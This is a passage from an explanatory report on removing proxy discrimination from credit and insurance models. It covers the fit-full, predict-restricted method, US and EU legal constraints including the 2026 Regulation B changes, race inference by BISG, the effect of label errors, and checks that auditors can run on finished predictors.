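The causal reading of w − rs is correct only if r measures the attribute's effect on w, and a regression coefficient may measure something else. Kilbertus and colleagues show this for an observable proxy, such as a person's name. Suppose landlords reject applicants with certain names, so that names affect addresses. Ethnicity affects names, but it also affects addresses in other ways, for example because people live near relatives. A regression of address on name mixes these influences, so subtracting its prediction would not remove exactly the name's effect. It would do so only if ethnicity did not affect names, or affected addresses only through names.

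They focus on proxies partly because the effect of race itself is hard to define. A researcher can change the name on an application but cannot randomly assign someone's race.

The direct effect c need not be causal either, since it can reflect selection as well as facts missing from the bank's records. If members of A face more obstacles to education, those who overcome them may be unusually determined, and determination may also help them repay. Among people with the same education, A would then look safer than it would without this selection.

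Johnson and colleagues avoid causal claims about borrowers because nobody can observe whether an applicant would have repaid as a member of another group. Their method needs only the model's prediction for the same applicant in another group, which they can get by changing one entry in the data.

More data of the same kind cannot settle which covariates are legitimate, because the 1,000 loans would look the same whether family attitudes or discriminatory universities had caused the difference in education. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, it is generally impossible to tell from the joint distribution of the data whether the most accurate predictor meets their requirement. They construct two causal models that produce identical data. In one, the best predictor uses only a resolving variable. In the other, the best predictor adds the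 attribute to a second covariate, and the sum always equals the resolving variable.

Evidence about whether a covariate is legitimate has to come from outside the model's data. For prior arrests, an analyst could compare arrest records with surveys that ask people about their own offences. If two groups report similar conduct but one has far more arrests, that is a reason to class arrests as suspect.

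## Obtaining the attribute for training and using it lawfully

To fit a full model, the analyst has to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, and many organisations don't have this information. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity. Mortgages are the exception, because a federal disclosure law requires lenders to record both. Even an organisation that holds the data may be reluctant to use them, because fitting a model with race can look like what discrimination law forbids.

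American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a good enough justification. An unaware model can have a disparate impact through its proxy effect. Fitting with the attribute removes the proxy effect but might count as disparate treatment.

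### The constitutional argument in the United States

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds public bodies, such as a court that uses a risk score to set bail. When a public body classifies people by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the body to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Yang and Dobbie argue that strict scrutiny should not apply to their algorithms. Courts distrust racial classifications because they treat people differently by race, whereas these algorithms use race to ensure that two defendants who differ only in race get the same prediction. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, they believe the algorithms would pass, because correcting proxy effects and historical biases is a compelling interest. They add that some scholars think discrimination is wrong because it harms disadvantaged groups, not because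 it classifies people, and that on this view using race to avoid such harm is not a violation.

The claim that nobody is treated differently by race is more accurate for the colorblinding-inputs algorithm than for the minorities-as-whites algorithm, which excludes every minority defendant from the estimation because of their race.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) recommend the same two-step procedure as a promising remedy but doubt that it is clearly legal. In their view, the procedure discriminates by group to spare people the effects of such discrimination. They expect that a law requiring private firms to use it could face a legal challenge for forcing them to discriminate.

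They also raise practical concerns. A firm that measures how well race predicts its costs might be tempted to use race deliberately. Measuring the effect openly could insult the people concerned, who would probably never notice a hidden proxy effect. Regulators may lack the expertise to check that a firm has carried out the procedure honestly.

*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, disputes the assumption that taking race into account is discrimination unless justified. Public bodies and employers routinely use information about race without facing strict scrutiny, for instance when they collect demographic data or try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. According to the article, a rule triggers strict scrutiny when it applies race to individuals mechanically and consistently favours one group. The article also argues that no prediction problem has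 a single correct model, so someone who does worse under a corrected model cannot simply claim a right to the uncorrected model's prediction.

The article discusses methods that use race in training but not in prediction, a category that includes fit-full, predict-restricted. It does not assume that this separation makes a method legal. A designer could use race in training to find close proxies for a group and then exclude its members, which would plainly be unlawful. The article considers the legal status unclear when the aim is to remove bias. A method is more vulnerable to legal challenge the more it seems to aim at proportional outcomes for their own sake, and easier to defend the better its designers can justify each choice on grounds of fairness.

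By that standard, fit-full, predict-restricted is in a fairly strong position. In the loan data, it lowers group A's average predicted risk by 1.1 points compared with the unaware model and raises group B's by 1.3. But it raises the predicted risk of the 100 members of A with high education and lowers that of the 150 members of B with low education. The change in a borrower's prediction depends only on education, whose excess weight the method corrects. The groups' average predicted risks also remain 14.5 points apart, so it would be hard to call the method a quota.

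Johnson and colleagues' treatment of suspect covariates is much harder to defend, because the bank has to look up each applicant's group and subtract that group's average. *Race-Aware Algorithms* says that adjusting scores by race to equalise outcomes is probably illegal. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, expressly forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores in this way.

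The Supreme Court has since become stricter, ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) against the use of race in admissions at two universities. It said that its precedents outside higher education recognised only two interests compelling enough to justify race-based government action: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing serious danger in prisons. This undermines Yang and Dobbie's fallback argument, because correcting historical biases in general is a much broader aim. It does less damage to their main argument, because the universities used race to choose between applicants, whereas fit-full, predict-restricted gives applicants with the same covariates the same prediction. But the ruling did not deal with statistical estimation, so a public body that adopted the method would still be taking a legal risk.

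### US credit rules in late 2026

Private lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. From 1977, it stated that Congress had intended the Act to cover disparate impact. The Federal Reserve based this conclusion on congressional reports, not on the wording of the Act.

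The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for Regulation B, reversed this in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. On this reading, a lender does not break the rule if its unaware model has a large but unintended proxy effect.

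Fitting a credit model with race is still risky under Regulation B. The official commentary allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants, but adds, "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." A formula that predicts from education alone seems to comply because it has no term for race, but the sentence does not make clear whether a variable used only for estimation also counts.

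The commentary also limits how lenders may use data on race. Regulation B lets them obtain some otherwise forbidden information to test themselves for discrimination, but they may not consider it when they evaluate creditworthiness. A lender that used such data to fit its credit score would have to argue that estimating the score's weights is separate from evaluating applicants.

Age is the easiest case because a lender is legally allowed to use it as a variable. The lender can include age when fitting the model and then decide whether to predict from it or average over it.

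The new rule therefore weakens the legal reason for removing a proxy effect without making the removal safer. Supervision changed before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in fair-lending supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

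The CFPB has also applied the reasoning of the admissions ruling to lending. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reports that it cited the decision when it restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to groups that would otherwise not get it. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. Fit-full, predict-restricted does not select borrowers by group as these programmes do, but the restriction shows that the regulator has little tolerance for the use of race.

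The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. A case in the District of Columbia seeks to have it set aside (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), and in October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, reply that other courts have consistently found that it does, and that a regulation cannot settle the question.

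Mortgage lenders have another reason to keep checking for proxy effects. According to Mondaq, they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws.

### European rules on sex and sensitive data

In the European Union, the best-known restriction concerns insurance. The Gender Directive of 2004 provides that using sex to calculate premiums must not lead to different premiums for individuals. It let member states exempt insurers that had accurate data showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption with effect from 21 December 2012.

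The directive's wording targets differences in individual premiums, although *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* summarises it as a ban on gender as a rating factor. An insurer that fits its model with sex and then averages sex out charges the same premium to a man and a woman whose other covariates are the same. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling also accept the use of sex in calculations for the whole portfolio, as long as individual premiums do not differ by sex. The directive therefore appears to leave more room for the method than the American commentary on credit scores does.

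For race, the main obstacle in Europe is data protection law, which restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems.

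Fit-full, predict-restricted suits the deletion requirement well, because the provider needs only the fitted model to make predictions. To refit the model on new data, though, the provider has to obtain the attribute again.

### How lenders keep race out of model-building

Lenders can reject the method out of caution even where the law is only unclear. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US financial institutions test their models for discrimination. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule and included nobody from smaller institutions.

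Many firms separate the people who build models from the people who test them. Only the testers have demographic data, and in some firms the modellers may not see the test results. One engineer described modellers having to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias automatically but limited how often they could run it, because they could work out demographic information from repeated runs.

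A lawyer at one institution said that people in the industry "don't think we can actually factor a person's demographics into" building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law but found that it leads firms to avoid newer methods of removing bias.

The most common alternative was drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity between groups shrinks. This can remove a problematic input, but the model is still trained without the protected attribute, so the remaining inputs can take over as proxies for it. A few firms instead trained thousands of candidate models and chose the one with the smallest disparity among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

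A firm could keep its testers and modellers separate and still use fit-full, predict-restricted. The testers would fit the full model and give the modellers only the constant and the coefficients of the legitimate covariates, which do not reveal any borrower's group. But race would still have been used to build the model, which the lawyers want to avoid.

Interview participants said that inspections by regulators motivated their work far more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk the firm would not review its models at all. These answers suggest that lenders might have less reason to search for proxy effects if federal inspectors stop looking for disparate impact under the new rule, whatever the courts decide about the Act.

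### Inferring race from names and addresses

Lenders that cannot ask about race often infer it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Black and colleagues' participants described as an industry standard. It combines two facts from census data, how common each group is among people with a given surname and how likely members of each group are to live in a given area:

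P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose that 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40 percent are Black, and that 1 in 10,000 white people and 3 in 10,000 Black people live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67 percent. An extended version of the method also uses first names.

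The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same group. Xin and colleagues point out that this is often wrong, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. The method has been controversial since the CFPB used it in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. It also covers only race and ethnicity. Black and colleagues found that lenders had no comparable method for most other protected attributes, such as disability, and that the acceptance of inferred race had discouraged lenders from asking borrowers directly.

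Xin and colleagues examine regressions in which an auditor treats inferred race as true race. Each inferred group contains some people from other groups, so its coefficient is an average of the true groups' effects, weighted by each true group's share of its members. This usually makes the groups look more alike than they are.

A method that infers the attribute can be accurate overall and still understate the difference between groups. For example, a population might have 900 people in a majority and 100 in a minority whose default rate is 10 points higher. A method that mislabels 5 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority is right for 92.5 percent of people. But the group it labels as the minority contains 70 actual members and 45 people from the majority, so the measured difference in default rates is 5.7 points instead of 10.

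For real data, Xin and colleagues linked voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race, to car insurance premiums by zip code. The errors in inferred race varied with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, and they remained correlated with the part of the premium that the regression did not explain. As a result, some disparities looked smaller with inferred race than with self-reported race, and others looked larger. Because the premiums are zip code averages, the study cannot show how large the distortion would be for individual customers' prices. Among the earlier comparisons that the paper reviews, two studies of mortgages found that inferred race exaggerated disparities, and a study of loan approvals found that it understated them.

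### The effect of wrong labels on the loan example

Wrong group labels distort the measured difference between groups in an audit. With the fit-full, predict-restricted method, they also bring back part of the proxy effect, because the full model can separate education from group membership only if the data correctly record who belongs to which group.

Suppose the bank's records give the wrong group for a random 20 percent of borrowers. On average, the loan data would then look like this:

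| | Low education, recorded A | Low education, recorded B | High education, recorded A | High education, recorded B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 390 | 210 | 140 | 260 |
| Defaults | 192 | 93 | 22 | 28 |
| Default rate | 49.2% | 44.3% | 15.7% | 10.8% |

Within each recorded group, the default rate is about 33.5 points higher for low education than for high education. The education coefficient is therefore about −0.335, compared with −0.30 with correct labels and −0.35 with no labels. About 3.5 points of the 5-point proxy effect remain, or 70 percent.

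With labels that are 80 percent correct, the full model removes only about 30 percent of the proxy effect. By the omitted-variable identity, the amount removed is the group coefficient times the difference in A's share between the two levels of education. With correct labels, this is 10 × 0.50 = 5 points. With the wrong labels included, the group coefficient falls to 4.9 points because each recorded group is a mixture, and the difference in A's recorded share falls to 0.30, so the model removes only 4.9 × 0.30, or about 1.5 points.

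The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, with coefficients in percentage points.

| Labels that are wrong | Coefficient of group A | Coefficient of high education | Proxy effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | −30.0 | 0% |
| 5% | 8.5 | −31.2 | 24% |
| 10% | 7.1 | −32.1 | 43% |
| 20% | 4.9 | −33.5 | 70% |
| 30% | 3.1 | −34.4 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | −35.0 | 100% |

Even a 5 percent error rate in the labels leaves about a quarter of the proxy effect. If the errors are purely random, the coefficient in this example always lies between the full model's and the unaware model's, so using the labels is still better than leaving them out.

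That reassurance does not apply to errors related to the covariates or the outcome. Suppose the bank guessed that everyone with low education belongs to A and everyone with high education belongs to B. It would be right for 750 of the 1,000 borrowers, but the labels would duplicate education exactly, so the regression could not separate their effects. Labels that were wrong at random for 25 percent of borrowers would be just as accurate, yet fitting with them would still remove 20 percent of the proxy effect. The labels help only if they contain information about group membership that the covariates lack.

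Inferred race can fail in a similar way, because it depends partly on where people live. Local accident rates also vary by area, so if an insurer's model includes them, the coefficient for inferred race may pick up some of their real effect. The analyst would then discard that part of the effect in the prediction step, and the method would remove too much.

One partial remedy is to enter the inferred probability in the regression, for example 0.67, instead of assigning each person to the most likely group. In a linear model without interactions, this recovers the correct coefficients if the probabilities are accurate among people with the same covariates, and if names and addresses do not help predict the outcome once we know a person's group and covariates. The standard formula leaves out education and income, so an analyst cannot assume that the first condition holds. In the North Carolina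 data, the errors are correlated with the unexplained part of premiums, which suggests that the second condition may not hold either.

The best check is to collect the true attribute for a sample of people and compare the covariates' coefficients when the model is fitted with the true labels and with the inferred ones. Comparing only the labels would show how accurate the inferred ones are, but not how much of the proxy effect remains.

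### When some people's group is missing

Often an organisation knows the group of only some people, for instance because answering is voluntary. Keeping everyone in the data and treating "not stated" as an additional group brings back part of the proxy effect, because the additional group mixes members of A and B, and education can act as a proxy for membership within it. If a random half of the borrowers in the loan data did not state their group and were treated this way, the coefficient of education would be about −0.328, and 57 percent of the proxy effect would remain.

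Fitting the model only on people who stated their group would give −0.30 on average. The bank could still score everyone, because prediction does not need the attribute. It would then adjust the constant so that the average prediction matches the default rate of all borrowers.

Leaving people out reduces precision somewhat, but it does not bias the coefficients if the full model is correct and the decision to answer depends only on group and covariates. Suppose members of A with low education answer less often than others. The default rate among those who answer is still 50 percent on average, so the regression gets the right coefficients. The coefficients will be biased if answering also depends on the outcome, for example if a bank asks about group membership only when it contacts people who have fallen behind on their payments.

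This also means that an organisation does not need the attribute for all its customers. It could survey a random sample, fit the model on the people who answer and apply the coefficients to everyone. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the covariates' coefficients precisely, and whether people answer must not depend on how their loans turned out.

### Training without seeing anyone's group

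*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* proposes a way to fit the full model when the insurer may not see the attribute. A trusted third party holds it instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. The insurer transforms its covariates, if it wishes to disguise them, and sends them to the third party with the claims data.
2. The third party matches these records with each customer's protected attribute.
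3. It fits a separate function for each group and averages the functions using fixed weights.
4. It returns the functions and the averaged prices to the insurer.

The insurer never learns any customer's group, but it receives the function for each group, so it learns how much group membership predicts. Prince and Schwarcz worry that this knowledge could tempt a firm to discriminate. The third party could avoid the problem by returning only a function for the averaged price.

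Some customers may not trust the third party either, so the paper also allows for attributes with random errors added by a privacy mechanism. In the oldest such mechanism, randomised response, chance determines whether each person answers truthfully, so no single answer reveals their group for certain. If 20 percent of the borrowers in the loan data gave the wrong group, someone recorded as A would have an 83 percent chance of belonging to A.

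Unlike the errors in inferred race, these errors follow a known rule, and an analyst who knows the error rate can undo their effect on the totals. Of the 600 borrowers with low education, 390 are recorded as A. This number consists of 80 percent of the real members of A and 20 percent of everyone else, which gives

recorded A = 0.2 × 600 + 0.6 × real A

The true number is therefore (390 − 120)/0.6 = 450. The same calculation for the 285 borrowers who defaulted gives (192 − 57)/0.6 = 225. The default rate for A with low education is 225/450, or 50 percent, as in the original data. Repeating this for the other categories restores the coefficient of −0.30, although nobody knows which individual labels are wrong.

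This privacy makes the estimates less precise, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies any chance variation in the counts. If 45 percent of the answers were wrong, the analyst would have to divide by 0.1, and a small data set would give almost useless estimates.

The analyst also needs the right error rate. If the bank assumed that 10 percent of the labels were wrong when the true figure was 20 percent, its corrected coefficient for education would be about −0.325, and half of the proxy effect would remain. The paper develops a second method for cases where the error rate is unknown. An organisation that designs its own privacy mechanism can avoid this problem by recording the error rate it used.

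## Checking the predictions and their accuracy

A regulator or colleague can test a finished predictor to see whether the analyst applied fit-full, predict-restricted correctly. They need the predictions, outcomes and protected attribute for a sample of people. The table shows the results of the main checks for the three models of the loan data.

| Check | Full model | Unaware model | Fit-full, predict-restricted |
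|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same when the group changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of high education, in points | −30 | −35 | −30 |
| Average prediction (actual default rate: 33.5%) | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Group gap, in points | 24.5 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Calibrated overall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calibrated within each group | Yes | No | No |

### Changing the attribute

The reviewer first changes each person's group, leaves the covariates as they are, and predicts again. If any prediction changes, the model still contains a direct effect. Johnson and colleagues call predictions that pass this check "indifferent". They point out that an analyst can pass it just by deleting the attribute before fitting, so the check cannot detect a proxy effect.

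It can also miss a direct effect if the analyst calculated some of the model's inputs, such as sex times age, from the attribute. To avoid this, the reviewer should change the attribute in the original record and recalculate every input.

### Comparing the weights

To detect a proxy effect, the reviewer fits a full model and compares its covariate weights with those of the predictor. In the loan data, this is the only check in the table that the unaware model fails and the fit-full, predict-restricted model passes.

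Non-linear models have no single weight for each covariate, so the reviewer can instead change a covariate's value and compare how much the two models' predictions change on average. Grabowicz and colleagues used measures of this kind on simulated data and found that dropping the attribute before training increased the influence of covariates associated with it. Errors can cancel out in an average, for instance if a model overstates the effect of smoking for the young and understates it for the old, so the reviewer should also compare subgroups.

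If the predictor is secret, the reviewer can work from its errors. Johnson and colleagues' formal definition of an impartial estimate implies a test in which the reviewer subtracts each prediction from the outcome, then regresses these errors on the covariates and the attribute. If the estimate is impartial, the coefficients on the covariates should be zero. The table shows the average errors in the loan data, in percentage points.

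| Actual minus predicted | Low education, A | Low education, B | High education, A | High education, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware model | 2.5 | −7.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Fit-full, predict-restricted | 4.5 | −5.5 | 4.5 | −5.5 |

With fit-full, predict-restricted, the errors depend only on the group. In the unaware model, they are also 5 points higher for high education than for low education within each group, which is the proxy effect. Johnson and colleagues combine the condition that errors depend only on the group with three others into an "impartiality score" from 0 to 1, where 0 means the predictions meet all four. In principle, adding random noise to the predictions would not worsen the score, so a good score is not evidence that the predictions are accurate.

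Both ways of comparing weights rely on the reviewer's own full model. If that model omits an important interaction or uses unreliable group labels, its weights may contain part of the proxy effect, so a flawed predictor could match them.

### The average and the group gap

The average prediction should equal the average outcome. This check detects a failure to centre the attribute, which would make the average prediction in the loan data 28 or 38 percent. But the unaware model passes the check too, and predictions can be correct on average overall but wrong within groups. Fit-full, predict-restricted predicts an average risk of 40 percent for group A, where 44.5 percent default, and 25.5 percent for group B, where 20 percent do. These errors are intentional, because the method leaves out the direct effect.

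The reviewer should report the group gap with and without the method. Removing a proxy effect can widen the gap or narrow it, so a smaller gap is not a sign of success. In a linear model, the group-gap formula gives the expected change. If the actual change differs, the analyst has probably made a mistake.

### Calibration overall and by group

A prediction is calibrated if it equals the average outcome among the people who receive it. Insurers want this property because customers who pay the same premium then cover their own claims on average, so no set of customers subsidises another (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026, *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*).

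The unaware model of the loan data is calibrated, but the fit-full, predict-restricted method is not. It predicts a default rate of 45.5 percent for borrowers with low education, of whom 47.5 percent default, and 15.5 percent for those with high education, of whom 12.5 percent default. Replacing each prediction with the actual default rate would correct these errors, but it would also turn the method back into the unaware model. With several covariates, recalibrating the score could bring back part of the proxy effect.

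The reviewer should therefore expect some miscalibration and check its size. In a linear model, it should equal the direct effect times the difference between the predicted and the average attribute, which here is 2 points for low education and −3 points for high education. Larger errors would suggest that the full model fits badly.

Calibration within groups is a stricter standard. Denuit and colleagues use the term multicalibration for premiums that are calibrated both overall and within each group. Among borrowers with a restricted prediction of 45.5 percent, 50 percent of A and 40 percent of B default, so the prediction is too low for A and too high for B. The unaware model has the same 10-point difference between the groups.

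Denuit and colleagues note that a premium calibrated within each group generally has to depend on the group, unless people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims in every group. When they don't, predictions can't be both calibrated within groups and equal for people with equal covariates. Denuit and colleagues recommend multicalibration for attributes that an insurer may legally use, such as disability in some markets. For other attributes, the within-group figures still show whose risk the method overstates, which matters especially in medicine, where a wrong prediction can affect treatment.

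### The coefficient-shift test

Regulators can check whether a single covariate acts as a proxy by comparing its coefficient with and without the protected attribute in the model, as Colorado's draft rule does. Huang and Hooker set a 10 percent threshold for a meaningful shift. They describe it as their own judgment and say that auditors should fix the threshold before looking at the data. In the loan data, the education coefficient shifts by 5 points out of 35, or 14 percent, so their rule would flag it with enough data.

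In their study of Illinois car insurers, the corrected standard error of the shift was 92 percent smaller on average than the uncorrected one. At Farmers Automobile, where the coefficient of local insurance losses shifted by 22.2 percent, the correction raised the test statistic from 1.07, below the 1.645 needed for significance, to 12.59. Every insurer's shift was significant after the correction, so which insurers they flagged depended only on the 10 percent threshold. They did not flag Metropolitan Group, whose shift was 9.3 percent.

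The test can also miss a proxy effect completely if the auditor applies it to a model's predictions or prices instead of actual outcomes. Suppose an auditor regresses the unaware model's predicted risks on education and gets a coefficient of −35 points. Adding group membership leaves the coefficient at −35, because borrowers with the same education have the same prediction whatever their group, even though the predictions contain the whole proxy effect. With actual defaults as the outcome, adding group membership moves the coefficient from −35 to −30.

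Huang and Hooker's regressions model quoted prices and explain only 44 percent of their variation on average. The researchers could find a shift because the prices also depend on factors missing from the regressions. The shifts therefore show how local losses, race and those missing factors are related in the prices. A regulator needs claims data to measure how much weight a covariate gains when an insurer fits its claims model without race.

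A percentage threshold can flag a shift that hardly affects anyone's prediction, such as a coefficient that falls by half from 0.2 to 0.1 points. Wrong group labels can also hide a shift. If 10 percent of the labels in the loan data were wrong at random, the measured shift for education would be about 8 percent, and the rule would not flag it. Xin and colleagues advise treating tests based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

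The test can also miss correlated covariates that act together as a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex ones, which are sets of variables that together indicate a protected characteristic. If 20 neighbourhood variables each shift by 5 percent, the test flags none of them, but their combined effect on some people's predictions may be large. The paper also says that practitioners like to grade proxies as low, medium or high, but that it is unclear how to set thresholds that work for different demographic groups. Comparing each person's predictions from the two models avoids both problems because it combines all the shifts.

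Strong correlation also makes it hard to tell which variable a model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines audits that use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. If a proxy and a harmless variable are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single trained model flags the proxy about half the time. Two auditors may reach opposite conclusions if they train the same kind of model on the same data from different random starting points. The paper recommends training many models and combining their results.

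Any measure of a proxy also depends on the population and on the other variables. In Tschantz's example, the language someone speaks at home indicates much more about whether they are an immigrant once we know which country they live in. Because there are so many ways to measure an association, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any variable a proxy. Tschantz suggests starting with the strongest proxies or those that raise other concerns.

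A non-significant result does not prove that a model is fair, since the sample may be too small. Huang and Hooker therefore test price differences between groups with equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the insurer. The insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a tolerance set in advance. If the interval is too wide to decide, the verdict is "insufficient information".

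They set the tolerance at 5 percent of the average premium, about $18.50 a year, and also limited the ratio between the groups' prices. All 34 insurers failed. After adjusting for local losses and for location in Chicago, prices were $34 to $158 higher in mainly non-white zip codes. But a predictor that uses only the covariates in the auditor's regression would pass this test whatever their weights, as long as the regression had the right form. The test therefore cannot detect a proxy effect in such a predictor, and neither can changing the attribute.

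### Measuring the proxy effect by variance

An insurer can summarise the proxy effect for a whole portfolio by subtracting each customer's restricted price from their unaware price, then dividing the variance of these differences by the variance of the unaware prices. The result is zero if the two prices differ by the same amount for every customer.

In the loan data, the differences are 2 percentage points for borrowers with low education and −3 for those with high education. Their variance is 0.0006 and that of the unaware predictions is 0.0294, so the measure, which is the ratio of the two, is 2 percent. In a linear model with a single covariate, the measure equals the square of the relative coefficient shift (0.143² = 0.02). Squaring makes the effect look small, even though the unaware prediction for borrowers with high education is almost a fifth lower than the restricted one, so the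 insurer should also report the largest differences for individual customers.

The sensitivity measure in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* cannot replace this comparison, because a premium with a total sensitivity of zero can still contain a proxy effect. In the paper's example with two attributes, adjusting the premium for only one of them left some of the total sensitivity in place.

### What the method costs in accuracy

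Among all predictors that use only the covariates, the one with the smallest mean squared error is the average outcome at each x, written E[Y | x]. To see why, call this average m(x) and let h(x) be any other predictor. Then

mean squared error of h = mean squared error of m + average of (h(x) − m(x))²

There is no further term because the errors of m average zero at every x. An accurate unaware model estimates m(x), so fit-full, predict-restricted cannot be more accurate on the same population and labels.

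In a linear model, the extra error has a simple form. The two predictions differ by c × (predicted s − average s), so the average squared difference is

c² × R² × variance of s

In the loan data, this is 0.10² × 0.242 × 0.2475 = 0.0006. Replacing R² with 1 − R² in the formula gives the unaware model's extra error over the full model, which is 0.0019. Removing the direct effect therefore adds about three times as much error as removing the proxy effect.

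Johnson and colleagues report errors of 13.84 for the full model, 13.91 for the unaware model and 13.93 for fit-full, predict-restricted. These are the square roots of the squared errors summed over all 1,000 borrowers, although their table labels them root mean squared errors. Averaging the squared errors instead gives root mean squared errors of 0.438, 0.440 and 0.440.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when companies compete. Suppose a bank sets its interest rates by the restricted predictions and a rival uses the unaware model. The rival can offer better terms to the 400 borrowers with high education, because its model predicts a default risk of 12.5 percent for them instead of 15.5 percent. If they all leave, the first bank keeps the 600 borrowers with low education, expects 273 defaults and gets 285. Before, the borrowers with high education offset these 12 extra defaults by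 defaulting less often than predicted. Insurers call this adverse selection, where customers who pay more than their expected cost leave and those who pay less stay.

A rule that binds every company would prevent rivals from undercutting each other in this way. Denuit and colleagues describe another safeguard: insurers can keep an accurate "technical premium" for internal use and compare it with the "commercial premium" that customers pay, to see who is subsidising whom and watch for adverse selection.

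### When past data are the wrong test

The accuracy argument assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that the population stays the same. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that reproduces them closely matches the records but repeats the discrimination.

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* proposes judging models by their error on fair outcomes, even though they learn from unfair ones. Its main proof covers additive bias, which shifts every outcome in a group by the same amount. Given enough data and a full model of the right form, averaging out the protected attribute s recovers the fair outcomes up to a constant. The unaware model generally does not recover them, because covariates correlated with s absorb part of the bias.

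In the example where clerks set interest rates by salary and race, the fair rate depends on salary alone. If race and zip code each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the mean squared error in predicting the fair rate is 1 for the full model, r² for the unaware model and zero for the averaged model. With a correlation of 0.6, the unaware model's error is 0.36.

The loan data show how biased labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true default rates in both groups are 40 percent for low education and 10 percent for high education, but staff wrongly recorded some late payments by members of A as defaults, adding 10 percentage points to A's recorded rate at both levels. The table gives each model's error, calculated the same way as Johnson and colleagues' figures.

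| Model | Error on recorded defaults | Error on true defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 13.84 | 13.62 |
| Unaware model | 13.91 | 13.55 |
| Fit-full, predict-restricted | 13.93 | 13.53 |

The restricted predictions are still 5.5 points too high for everyone, because they preserve an average that includes the false defaults. Nothing in the data shows the right constant, or even that the labels are biased. If the 10 points reflected real differences in default, the first column would be the right test.

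The proof does not cover bias that varies with the covariates. In one earlier version of the loan data, the groups differ only at low education. If false records for A caused that whole difference, the true gap between the two levels of education is 20 points. Averaging over population shares gives 25.5 points and the unaware model gives 27.5, so averaging leaves most of the error. The method also does not help if clerks who could not see race used zip code in its place. The full model would then give zip code all the weight the clerks gave it and give race none, and the prediction step would keep that weight.

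The method can still work well outside the conditions of the proof. In one experiment, *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* used photographs of celebrities to train a neural network to recognise blond hair. The training data wrongly labelled half of the blond men as not blond, so the bias affected only one combination of hair colour and gender. Coloured markings on the photographs indicated each person's gender. At the prediction stage, the network classified every photograph once with each marking, and the final prediction was a weighted average of the two results.

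The averaged predictions were nearly as accurate as those of a network trained on correct labels. A network trained on the wrong labels without the markings did poorly, especially for blond men, because it could use features such as face shape as proxies for gender. On two standard data sets, one on reoffending and one on German credit, the method performed much like a model that dropped the attribute. Nobody knows the fair outcomes for those data, so we cannot tell which model comes closer to them.

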